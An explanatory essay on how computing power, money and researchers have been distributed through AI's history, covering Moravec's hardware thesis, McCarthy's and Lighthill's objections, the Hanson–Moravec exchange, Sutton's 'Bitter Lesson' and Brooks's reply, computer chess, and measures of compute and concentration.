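# How Computing Power, Money and Researchers Have Been Distributed in the History of AI

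## Compute, concentration and kinds of hardware: the terms and the measures

For most of the time since artificial intelligence (AI) research began in the 1950s, a few universities, government laboratories and companies held much of the computing power, money and trained people it used. Historians and forecasters of the field disagree about whether AI advanced at the pace it did because these resources were scarce, because few institutions held them, or for other reasons, such as a shortage of good ideas.

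The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, tied the arrival of intelligent machines to the growth of computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, his former teacher and one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already good enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the available hardware and software often determined which ideas could succeed, so a good idea might fail for decades because no machine of its time ran it well.

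Moravec, McCarthy and Hooker disagree about the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would have sped up progress most at a given time. If every AI laboratory in 1980 had suddenly had computers a hundred times faster, Moravec's view implies that the field would have jumped ahead by years, and McCarthy's that little would have changed until somebody had the missing insight. On Hooker's view, the effect would have depended on which machines got faster, since extra speed on a computer that suits logic programs may do little for a method that multiplies large tables of numbers. The binding constraint may also have been different in 1970 than in 2020.

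In outline, the resources moved as follows:

- Mid-1960s: American defence money gives AI researchers access to $10 million computers, by Moravec's account.
- Around 1990: after two decades of thinner budgets, researchers work on $10,000 workstations, and soon on personal computers.
- Around 2010: researchers turn graphics chips to AI. The computing power that goes into a notable new system starts doubling about every six months instead of every 20 or so, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).
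- From late 2015: large companies build systems with 10 to 100 times the computing power of the rest.
- Today: most AI computing power sits in the data centres of a handful of companies.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and training

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge as facts and rules and the program reasons from them by logic. A medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", along with hundreds of others. Such a program can run on a modest computer, but people have to supply the rules.

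A neural network gets its knowledge from examples rather than from rules that people write. It consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A procedure called training feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights stay fixed and people can use the network. Researchers call this use inference, or running the model.

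Running a neural network takes roughly two operations per connection for each piece of input, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of the computing power behind AI models, applies this arithmetic in its guide *Estimation* to the original transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend. Running that network takes about 310 million operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats, so the training took 3 × 310 million × 7.5 billion, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

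So a single use takes almost no computing power compared with training. But a company with a billion users runs its models so often that the totals can be similar. OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 to serve its products and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Treating a company's total computing power as a measure of its research effort will therefore overstate that effort, perhaps by a factor of two.

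### Total operations and operations per second

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power used to develop or run AI, and people use it for two quantities. One is a total, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of real numbers. The other is a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). They stand to each other as distance does to speed:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

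Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

OpenAI reported in 2020 that iGPT-L, one version of its picture-generating network Image GPT, took about 2,500 "V100-days" to train. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, Epoch AI gets

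2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The total would be the same for 2,500 chips running for one day as for 100 chips running for 25 days. The difference doesn't matter for the finished model, but it matters a lot to the researchers, because a group that waits 25 days for each result can try far fewer things in a year. The total is therefore the natural measure for a model, while speed is the natural measure for a laboratory.

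Estimates of this kind are rough. Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format for Image GPT, and even the estimates it labels "confident" have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. For its "speculative" estimates, which include GPT-4, the factor is about 31. Errors of this size are too large to rank two similar models reliably, but they matter little in a long historical series, because the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to more than a hundred notable systems rises from about 30,000 operations in 1952 to nearly 10²⁴ in 2022.

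### MIPS, H100-equivalents and comparisons across eras

Writers on the earlier decades usually give speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a machine's program, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, counts as a 1-MIPS machine. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts its speed at about 150 million times that of a person with pencil and paper who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

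The current unit for large stocks of hardware is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. To convert other chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The "8-bit" matters here because a chip handles numbers in short, coarse formats much faster than in long, precise ones. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 34 trillion operations per second in a 64-bit format and 3,958 trillion in an 8-bit one. The higher figure applies only when the chip can skip part of the work because many of the numbers are zero. Without that shortcut, the 8-bit rate (the "dense" rate, which Epoch AI uses) is half as high, but still nearly 60 times the 64-bit rate.

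Comparisons across decades are harder still. If one treats an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation, a VAX would have needed some 250 million years to train that version of Image GPT. The two units count different things, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Nordhaus faced a deeper problem, because the jobs themselves changed, from adding up ledgers to simulating physics, and no single test fits them all. He linked a series of tests, each suited to its period, into one index. To check the index, a colleague timed a Dell computer on plain additions and multiplications. The direct result was 470 billion times manual speed, while the index had given 410 billion, which is close for a chain that spans a century. The tests agreed less well over short periods. Two of them, run on the same 30 personal computers, gave yearly improvements of 38% and 24%, and Nordhaus never found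 the reason for the difference.

Anders Sandberg raised a similar worry in the 1998 discussion of Moravec's work that includes Hanson's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He said MIPS ratings depend on the choice of test and the machine's design, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Moravec replied that the tests he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. Peak rates deserve more suspicion than MIPS ratings. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dismisses the peak rate as "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing", and the H100-equivalent is based on peak rates. All these units are accurate enough to show the thousandfold differences that most of the historical argument depends on, but not to show which of two companies is 20% ahead.

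### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a resource that its few largest holders have. Competition regulators long measured it in markets by adding up the market shares of the top four to eight firms, a total that OpenStax's *Corporate Mergers* calls the concentration ratio.

In an invented example, ten laboratories have ten researchers each and 100 units of computing power between them. Two laboratories have 30 units each, and the other eight have 5 each. The total then doubles in one of two ways. In a boom at the top, one of the two large laboratories grows to 128 units and the other to 40, while the small ones fall to 4 each. In a spread, every laboratory ends up with 20 units, and the number of researchers per laboratory grows to 50.

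| | Start | Boom at the top | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Researchers | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Share of the two largest laboratories | 60% | 84% | 20% |
| Average per researcher | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Median per researcher | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maximum per researcher | 3.0 | 12.8 | 0.4 |

In the boom, the average doubles and the best-equipped researchers have more than four times what they had, but the median researcher (the one in the middle of the ranking) is worse off. In the spread, everybody's share shrinks towards the same low level, although the field owns twice as much. Moravec describes something like the spread for 1960 to 1990. Computers became cheaper and more numerous, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS.

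In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which of these figures should track progress. If progress depended on the median researcher's machine, Hanson said, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the most powerful machine, Moravec's figures for typical workstations proved little, and he would have to show what the best-equipped AI researcher had in each year. Moravec considered an extreme case in which the machines of 99% of AI sites went to the remaining 1%. This would have raised power per site a hundredfold, which he estimated was about a seven-year advantage (seven annual doublings make 128). He also guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. The exchange left open how much progress the dismissed researchers would have made, which can't be determined from hardware measures.

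The share of the largest few does not measure how unequal those few are. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, accounts for this by squaring every holder's percentage share and adding the squares, so that a monopolist scores 10,000. In the boom above, the index is 64² + 20² + 8 × 2² = 4,528. If the two leaders each held 42%, their joint share would still be 84%, but the index would drop to 3,560.

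### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models), rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts a chip that Microsoft rents to OpenAI as Microsoft's when it measures ownership and as OpenAI's when it measures use.

Counting compute by owner or by user changes both the names on the list and the degree of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the very large data-centre owners Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A parent company's holdings are also a poor guide to what its laboratory can use. Google rents many of its chips to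 customers and needs others for search and advertising, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use only some of them.

The term "use" is also imprecise. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not control but earns some revenue from. Counting these machines would raise OpenAI's total by around a quarter, on the same estimates. I would include them when asking who profits from AI, but not when asking who could do research.

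### Three kinds of hardware

General-purpose hardware, such as the processor in a laptop or workstation, can run any program. Special-purpose hardware is built for one kind of computation. Google, for example, designed its TPUs around multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Repurposed hardware was first made for another market. Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for images and video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that they suited neural networks, because both uses involve many simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time.

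Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialised for the task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes, as it usually does in research, instead of buying another machine. The gap can be much wider than tenfold. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that worked out chess moves at a rate an ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to match. Its general-purpose part ran at about a thousand MIPS. Anyone who lists Deep Blue in a table of AI computing power has to choose between these figures, and the higher one applies only to chess.

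Hardware can also move from one kind to another. Around 2010, researchers repurposed graphics cards that Nvidia had made for other customers. The H100 is descended from such cards and is still called a GPU, but Nvidia sells it for data centres and equips it with a "Transformer Engine" for language models, so it is much closer to a TPU than to a games card.

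## The view that computing power set the pace

Hans Moravec came to his view while working on robot vision. At Stanford in the early 1970s, he wrote programs that calculated distance from pairs of pictures. The laboratory's PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the decade, was far too slow to run them in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) worked out how much more speed was needed.

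Moravec estimated that the human visual system processes ten pictures of a million points every second and applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to each. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one such picture, so it was 1,000 × 10 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow to match human vision. Since a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, he lowered the figure to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision. A separate calculation based on the number of neurons gave about a million PDP-10s for the whole brain.

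He thought the shortage also sent researchers in the wrong direction. They lacked the computing power for brute-force methods, so they spent years looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them with people trying to build an aeroplane around a weak engine. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", even a bad design, and its builders can then learn from the flight.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He pointed out that on Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could process a whole picture in 160,000 seconds, or almost two days, and the newer KL-10 could do it in about nine hours. If vision lacked only power, McCarthy argued, someone should be able to demonstrate the brute-force solution in slow motion, but he denied that anyone knew such solutions to most AI problems. This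 argument is strong against the claim that the methods already existed, but weaker against the claim that speed limits how fast people find methods, because a researcher who waits nine hours for each picture can try very few programs. McCarthy also granted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Two decades later, Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that general computer power had grown a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a single AI program had stayed near 1 MIPS. As prices fell, AI groups bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones.

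| Period | Typical AI computer | Approximate price | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

These prices are approximate, and Moravec elsewhere gives $10 million for the mid-1960s. He attributes the decline to shrinking defence budgets and a growing number of research groups. Even if total funding had held steady, the growth in groups alone would have meant a cheaper machine for each.

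Individual researchers also gained computing power while the line was flat. A PDP-10 served many people at once, and in his 1976 essay Moravec estimated that each user got about a tenth of its power. A researcher who moved to a 1-MIPS workstation in the mid-1980s therefore had roughly ten times more computing power than before, yet Moravec reports no jump in results until the 1990s. This is weak evidence against his view, unless a tenfold increase was too small to matter.

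After 1990 the price of a typical AI computer stopped falling, so each new generation of chips meant a faster machine. The speed available to a program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec matches what AI programs achieved to the speeds of their computers. A vision program can follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. At the end of the 1980s, programs on 10-MIPS computers read print using letter-shape detectors that people had built by hand, while later programs running at more than 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

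Moravec argued that the shift towards learning happened because faster machines changed what worked best, as well as speeding up the old methods. On a 1-MIPS machine, a hand-tuned program makes the best use of scarce computation. At 100 MIPS, a program can evaluate many hypotheses, but it has more adjustable numbers than its programmers have time to set, and an automatic procedure sets them better.

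The timing fits Moravec's thesis, but his examples come from one part of the field. Hanson objected in 1998 that many AI researchers had long avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would speed up work on the first group of problems but not the second. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce conscious thought alone, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also help researchers gather that knowledge faster. Moravec conceded that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted,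 and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

Two years later, in *Ripples and Puddles*, he narrowed his claim. The belief that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, he wrote, but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. The evidence of the 1990s supports this claim much better than his original one.

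### Computer chess and Deep Blue

Chess gave Moravec something close to a controlled comparison, because chess programs ran on fast machines during the decades when the rest of AI did not. A winning program was worth millions of dollars in free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess at some point. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a Control Data machine. Moravec (1978) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that this machine was about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers.

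Chess programs play better on faster computers because they can look further ahead. A program searches through possible moves and replies, scores each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Each extra move it looks ahead multiplies the number of positions. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that a program must be about a thousand times faster to look four plies further (two moves by each side). Looking another four plies ahead would take another thousandfold increase in speed.

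Chess programs' ratings have risen with computing power. On the Elo scale, a player who is 200 points stronger can expect to score about three points out of four. Moravec (1998), in *Agony to ecstasy*, reports that computer chess rose from 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that the machines explored grew ten millionfold. That is about 270 points for each tenfold increase. AI Impacts, a research group, could not find his sources for the ratings, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a similar gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in those programs' ratings.

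The 88% figure overstates hardware's contribution. Chess programmers' ideas improved over the same years as their machines, so the regression attributes some of the gains from software to hardware. A more direct test is to run a modern program on an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports an estimate that Stockfish, a leading program, would match Deep Blue's level on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994. IBM reached that level three years later, in 1997, with a supercomputer. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates that modern software is worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or roughly 500 to 700 points at 242 points per tenfold increase. Better ideas could therefore have replaced the supercomputer, but nobody had them in 1997, and the people who later found them could test their programs on much faster machines.

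The history of Deep Blue gives this view mixed support. Its ancestor ChipTest searched 50,000 positions per second in 1986, and Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searched at least 700,000. The Deep Blue that lost to Garry Kasparov in February 1996 had 216 chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The version that beat him in May 1997 had 480 chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that this version averaged 126 million positions per second over the longer searches of the match and reached a maximum of 330 million.

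Moravec got his figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue by multiplying 200 million positions per second by the 16,000 instructions an ordinary computer uses for each position. Hsu thought the work his chips did for one position would take up to 40,000 instructions, which gives up to 8 million MIPS. Using Deep Blue's measured average speed instead of 200 million positions per second, Moravec's method gives 2 million MIPS and Hsu's gives up to 5 million.

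The machine's speed roughly doubled between the two matches. The Deep Blue team's planning rule was 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, which makes a doubling worth about 60 points. The results went from a 4–2 defeat to a 3½–2½ win, which taken literally is a swing of about 180 points, though six games are far too few to measure one. Campbell and colleagues had decided after the first match that the search was good enough, and they spent most of the time before the second on the evaluation function, which scores positions. The number of chess features it recognised grew from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Hsu wrote of the 1996 defeat that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice", and the team passed up a further two- to fourfold speedup to work on chess knowledge.

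Faster machines accounted for most of the improvement in chess programs over forty years, though knowledge probably mattered more in the final year. Chess also had an advantage over most of AI, because Claude Shannon had described the basic search method by 1950 and programs could use every later gain in speed.

### Moravec's exchange with Robin Hanson

Hanson asked Moravec what the fastest machine was that any AI researcher had between 1960 and 1990. Moravec answered that AI had no supercomputers outside a few exceptional areas. He said that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need them, that nearly all the machines were in nuclear weapons laboratories or breaking codes, and that the few million dollars spent on AI over decades would not have bought one. Some laboratories had Connection Machines, but Moravec said they got little use. His claim about money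 is hard to reconcile with his other writing. He had described AI researchers of the mid-1960s using $10 million supercomputers, and in 1978 he had estimated that the largest scientific computers cost around $10 million and ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, which cost $500,000 new. At those prices, twenty laboratories that each contributed the price of a PDP-10 could have bought one of these computers, though the money would not have covered the staff to run it.

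Moravec's objection to Hanson's plan to fire most researchers and pool their computers was political. He argued that concentrating the machines at 1% of sites would cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, this would still be a good bargain, because with a tenth of the money and a hundredth of the researchers, each remaining researcher would have ten times as much. Moravec conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but maintained that computing power set the pace under current conditions. Four days later he offered a small model.

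A researcher costs $100,000 a year in the model, and so does a workstation with support. In year 1 the workstation has 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much. A researcher who spends twice as much gets a computer twice as fast, and the price of computing halves every year. The waiting time is therefore the number of doublings between the starting speed and the target:

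years = log₂(100,000,000 ÷ starting MIPS)

For 100 MIPS this gives 19.9, which Moravec rounds to year 20. In his other three scenarios, he fires some of the researchers and gives the rest faster computers.

| Researchers | Computer budget each | Starting MIPS | Moravec's year | Unrounded | Unrounded, if saved wages also buy computers | Researcher-years by Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
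| 1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 200 | 19 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 800 | 17 | 16.9 | 16.0 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 10,000 | 14 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 140 |

Moravec redistributes only the computer budget, which stays at $100 million a year. He leaves out the wages of the dismissed researchers, which come to $50 million in the second scenario and $99 million in the last. If the remaining researchers spent that money on hardware too, each of the 500 would have $300,000 for computing instead of $200,000, and each of the ten would have $19.9 million instead of $10 million. The dates would barely change, because wages make up half of the original spending. Adding all of them could at most double the computer budget, and one doubling would bring the dates forward by one year.

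The total amount of computing is the same in all four of Moravec's scenarios, because each spends the same $100 million on it. Firing people helps only if the decisive program needs a very fast machine to itself. If progress comes from many experiments that each fit on a small machine, 1,000 workstations can run as many of them as ten supercomputers, and there are a hundred times as many people to think them up. The AI that the ten-person plan produces early would also be expensive. It would cost $10 million a year to run in year 14, and the price would fall to that of a workstation only in about year 20, when the 1,000 researchers would have had their own AI anyway.

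Moravec did not believe in the ten-person plan. Its members would have 140 researcher-years to make the same discoveries, compared with 20,000 for the full field, so each would have to be about 140 times as productive. He saw AI research as quickly repeating the evolution of nervous systems through trial and error. He thought this was fast because hundreds of thousands of people in information technology contributed. Most of their contributions were small, and many depended on luck, which was more likely with more people trying.

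Moravec gave up the simple version of his thesis with this answer. If more researchers means more chances of a discovery, the growth in their number between 1960 and 1990 should have produced some progress even without faster computers, but he says the field stalled. His two claims are consistent only if researchers and computing power are complements, so that adding more of one achieves little unless the other also grows.

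Hanson called the model a start. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials success takes, what each trial costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. A production function, which economists use to calculate output from any combination of inputs, would be better still. It would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and a given machine speed, and one could then calculate the best research plan. Hanson noted that this plan might be strange. If a larger workforce were no less efficient per head, the world should stop AI research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither man had numbers to put into such a function, but economists have since tried to estimate it.

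Another reader, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't just buy a $20 million supercomputer for AI. Moravec thought that a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the point. He preferred to keep working "patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years, because computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time. He accepted that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day decide to give its researchers far more computing power. Large companies did much the same from late 2015, when they began building systems with 10 to 100 times the computing power of the rest. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, that lead equals three to seven years of progress. If chips improve more slowly, it equals more.

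### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward, gave the best-known general form of this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that the available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers naturally try to improve a program by building in what people know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and methods that can turn more computation into better results overtake those built on human knowledge, which by then have stopped improving. He identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

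Besides chess, he cites a speech recognition competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go, early programmers used human knowledge to avoid search. Success came twenty years after chess, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

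Sutton's claim is easier to defend than Moravec's because it needs no estimate of the brain's power and sets no date. It also leaves a large role for ideas, since more computation is useful only once somebody has found a method that improves with it. But Sutton denies that knowledge of the subject, such as chess strategy or phonetics, helps in the long run.

Deep Blue supports this view less clearly than Sutton suggests. He describes the winning approach as simpler and based on search, with special hardware and software, which is fair when compared with programs that tried to imitate a human player's thinking. But Campbell and colleagues report that people created and tuned most of the machine's 8,000 features by hand, that grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and that a database of 700,000 grandmaster games guided its openings. They write that its success "was not the result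 of any one factor". Deep Blue combined massive search with a great deal of chess knowledge, so the 1997 match doesn't show how much each contributed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, with what became the standard rebuttal. He argued that AI still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-labeling networks owe much of their success to convolution, a design that makes the network look for the same pattern everywhere in the image. People build this in because they know that objects can appear anywhere, and a network that had to learn it would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the rest of the network and the training procedure, and they label the training images, which Brooks counts as another way of building in knowledge.

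Sutton and Brooks agree about convolution more than their titles suggest, because Sutton also lists it among the few things built into modern vision networks. They disagree about what to count. Sutton thinks a general design that works on any photograph takes little human work and lasts, unlike a hand-made detector for one kind of object. Brooks wants to count all the human work, along with the electricity and the hardware. Counted that way, the learning systems of 2019 were expensive, and only very large companies could afford to train many of them. Brooks thought this was not a sustainable way to make progress. He added that chips were improving more slowly, so computing would not keep getting cheaper as Sutton assumed.

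Brooks was right about who could pay, but the cost did not stop the growth. The computing power used for notable systems was still doubling about every six months in the years after he wrote, because companies bought more chips as well as better ones. In Sutton's account, cheaper computation eventually reaches every researcher, but when growth comes from spending, only those who can spend benefit. Thompson and colleagues make the same point from their chess data. Each further 242 points takes ten times the computation, which would cost ten times as much if the price of computing stopped falling.

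### Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware

Moravec's first forecast was wrong. In 1976 he expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a million machines of roughly the PDP-10's class, or one machine's worth per dollar. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

Moravec's 1998 forecast was more careful. He estimated the retina's work at 1,000 MIPS by comparing it with robot vision programs, then multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, to get 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. From the prices of 150 computers built since 1900, he projected that machines of that power would be cheap in the 2020s and in homes before 2030. His estimate of the brain's power is the weaker part of the forecast. In the 1998 discussion to which Hanson also contributed, Anders Sandberg counted signals between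 groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times as much. Moravec supported his own figure by noting that Deep Blue matched Kasparov with a thirtieth of that power. He called it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but there is no independent evidence for that fraction.

Moravec's projection has held up well in raw speed. A single H100's peak rate is a third of his target in the 64-bit format and about 20 times the target in the 8-bit format. He set the target in instructions, so the comparison is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The H100 also sells for far more than $1,000, and whether it is cheap in Moravec's sense depends on the number format. His deadline is still a few years off.

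Critics often hold Moravec to an earlier date than the one he recalled giving. In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec of 1988 predict strong AI for about 2010. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that in the 1980s he had forecast brain-equivalent power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. As with Hanson's question about the median and the maximum, the date depends on which computer is meant, because a supercomputer would reach that power many years before a desktop machine.

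Moravec gave a partial answer in his 1998 article. He expected that "big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machine inside a robot, would do the training, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. By the beginning of 2022, the largest training runs took nearly 10²⁴ operations. A computer running at his brain-equivalent speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 300 years to complete one, and a factory computer 1,000 times as fast would need about four months. The kind of cheap hardware he forecast is enough to run a capable system, but developing one at that scale takes a machine that very few people have.

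## The view that ideas and knowledge set the pace

McCarthy had doubted Moravec's brute-force plan in 1976, and three decades later he still thought that slow computers had not held AI back. He wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Moravec had judged those computers, PDP-10s and their contemporaries, to be about a million times too slow.

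McCarthy argued that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to write down. If a computer needs a huge amount of computation to match a person at a task, its designers don't yet understand how to do the task efficiently. He thought chess programs substituted computation for understanding. He complained that computer chess had become a competition, as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing instead of using them to study inheritance.

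McCarthy also thought that ideas about thinking arrive very late, even when they don't depend on machines. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". McCarthy points out in *AI will be simple* that Boole invented it 150 years later. Boole in turn missed predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". These steps needed only pen and paper, so an idea can be missing for a century for reasons unrelated to hardware. The examples don't show that AI was waiting for ideas of this kind.

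McCarthy's claim about the old machines is very hard to disprove, because nobody knows how to show that no undiscovered program could run on a PDP-10 and think as well as a person. His view of Go is easier to check. In 2007 Go programs were still weak, and he blamed a missing idea. People divide a Go position into regions, analyse each one, and then work out how the regions affect one another, while chess programs treat the board as a whole. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, although nobody had programmed this skill into it. Its networks had learned to judge positions from examples of play. McCarthy was right that Go needed a new idea, but the one that worked, combining learning with search, was not the one he had in mind, and it took far more computation than any machine of the 1970s could supply.

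### The combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, gave a technical reason why faster machines might achieve little. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion: as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows explosively. In theorem proving, he wrote, this was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to survey the field, and British funders lost confidence in AI after his report.

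Suppose a program must find a sequence of steps, such as the lines of a proof, and has ten choices at each step. There are 10 possible sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10ⁿ of n steps. A machine that can check a million sequences in the available time can look six steps ahead. A machine a thousand times faster can check a billion, which takes it to nine steps. In general,

extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(choices per step)

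| Choices per step | Steps reached with 1 million sequences | Steps reached with 1 billion sequences | Gain from a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 5.6 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

If the shortest proof has 30 steps and there are ten choices at each step, a machine that checks a billion sequences per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 30 billion years. But if the programmer knows enough about the subject to rule out eight of the ten choices at every step, the original machine finishes in about a second.

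This is a strong argument for knowledge over speed, but the last column of the table also shows that extra speed helps more once knowledge has narrowed the search. In chess, Hsu's estimate that searching four more plies takes a thousandfold speed-up implies about 5.6 choices per ply, although a player usually has around 35 legal moves. The difference comes mostly from alpha-beta pruning, a 1950s procedure that skips lines of play that can't affect the decision. With pruning, faster hardware brought steady improvement for decades, because machine speed grew exponentially, as does the work of searching deeper.

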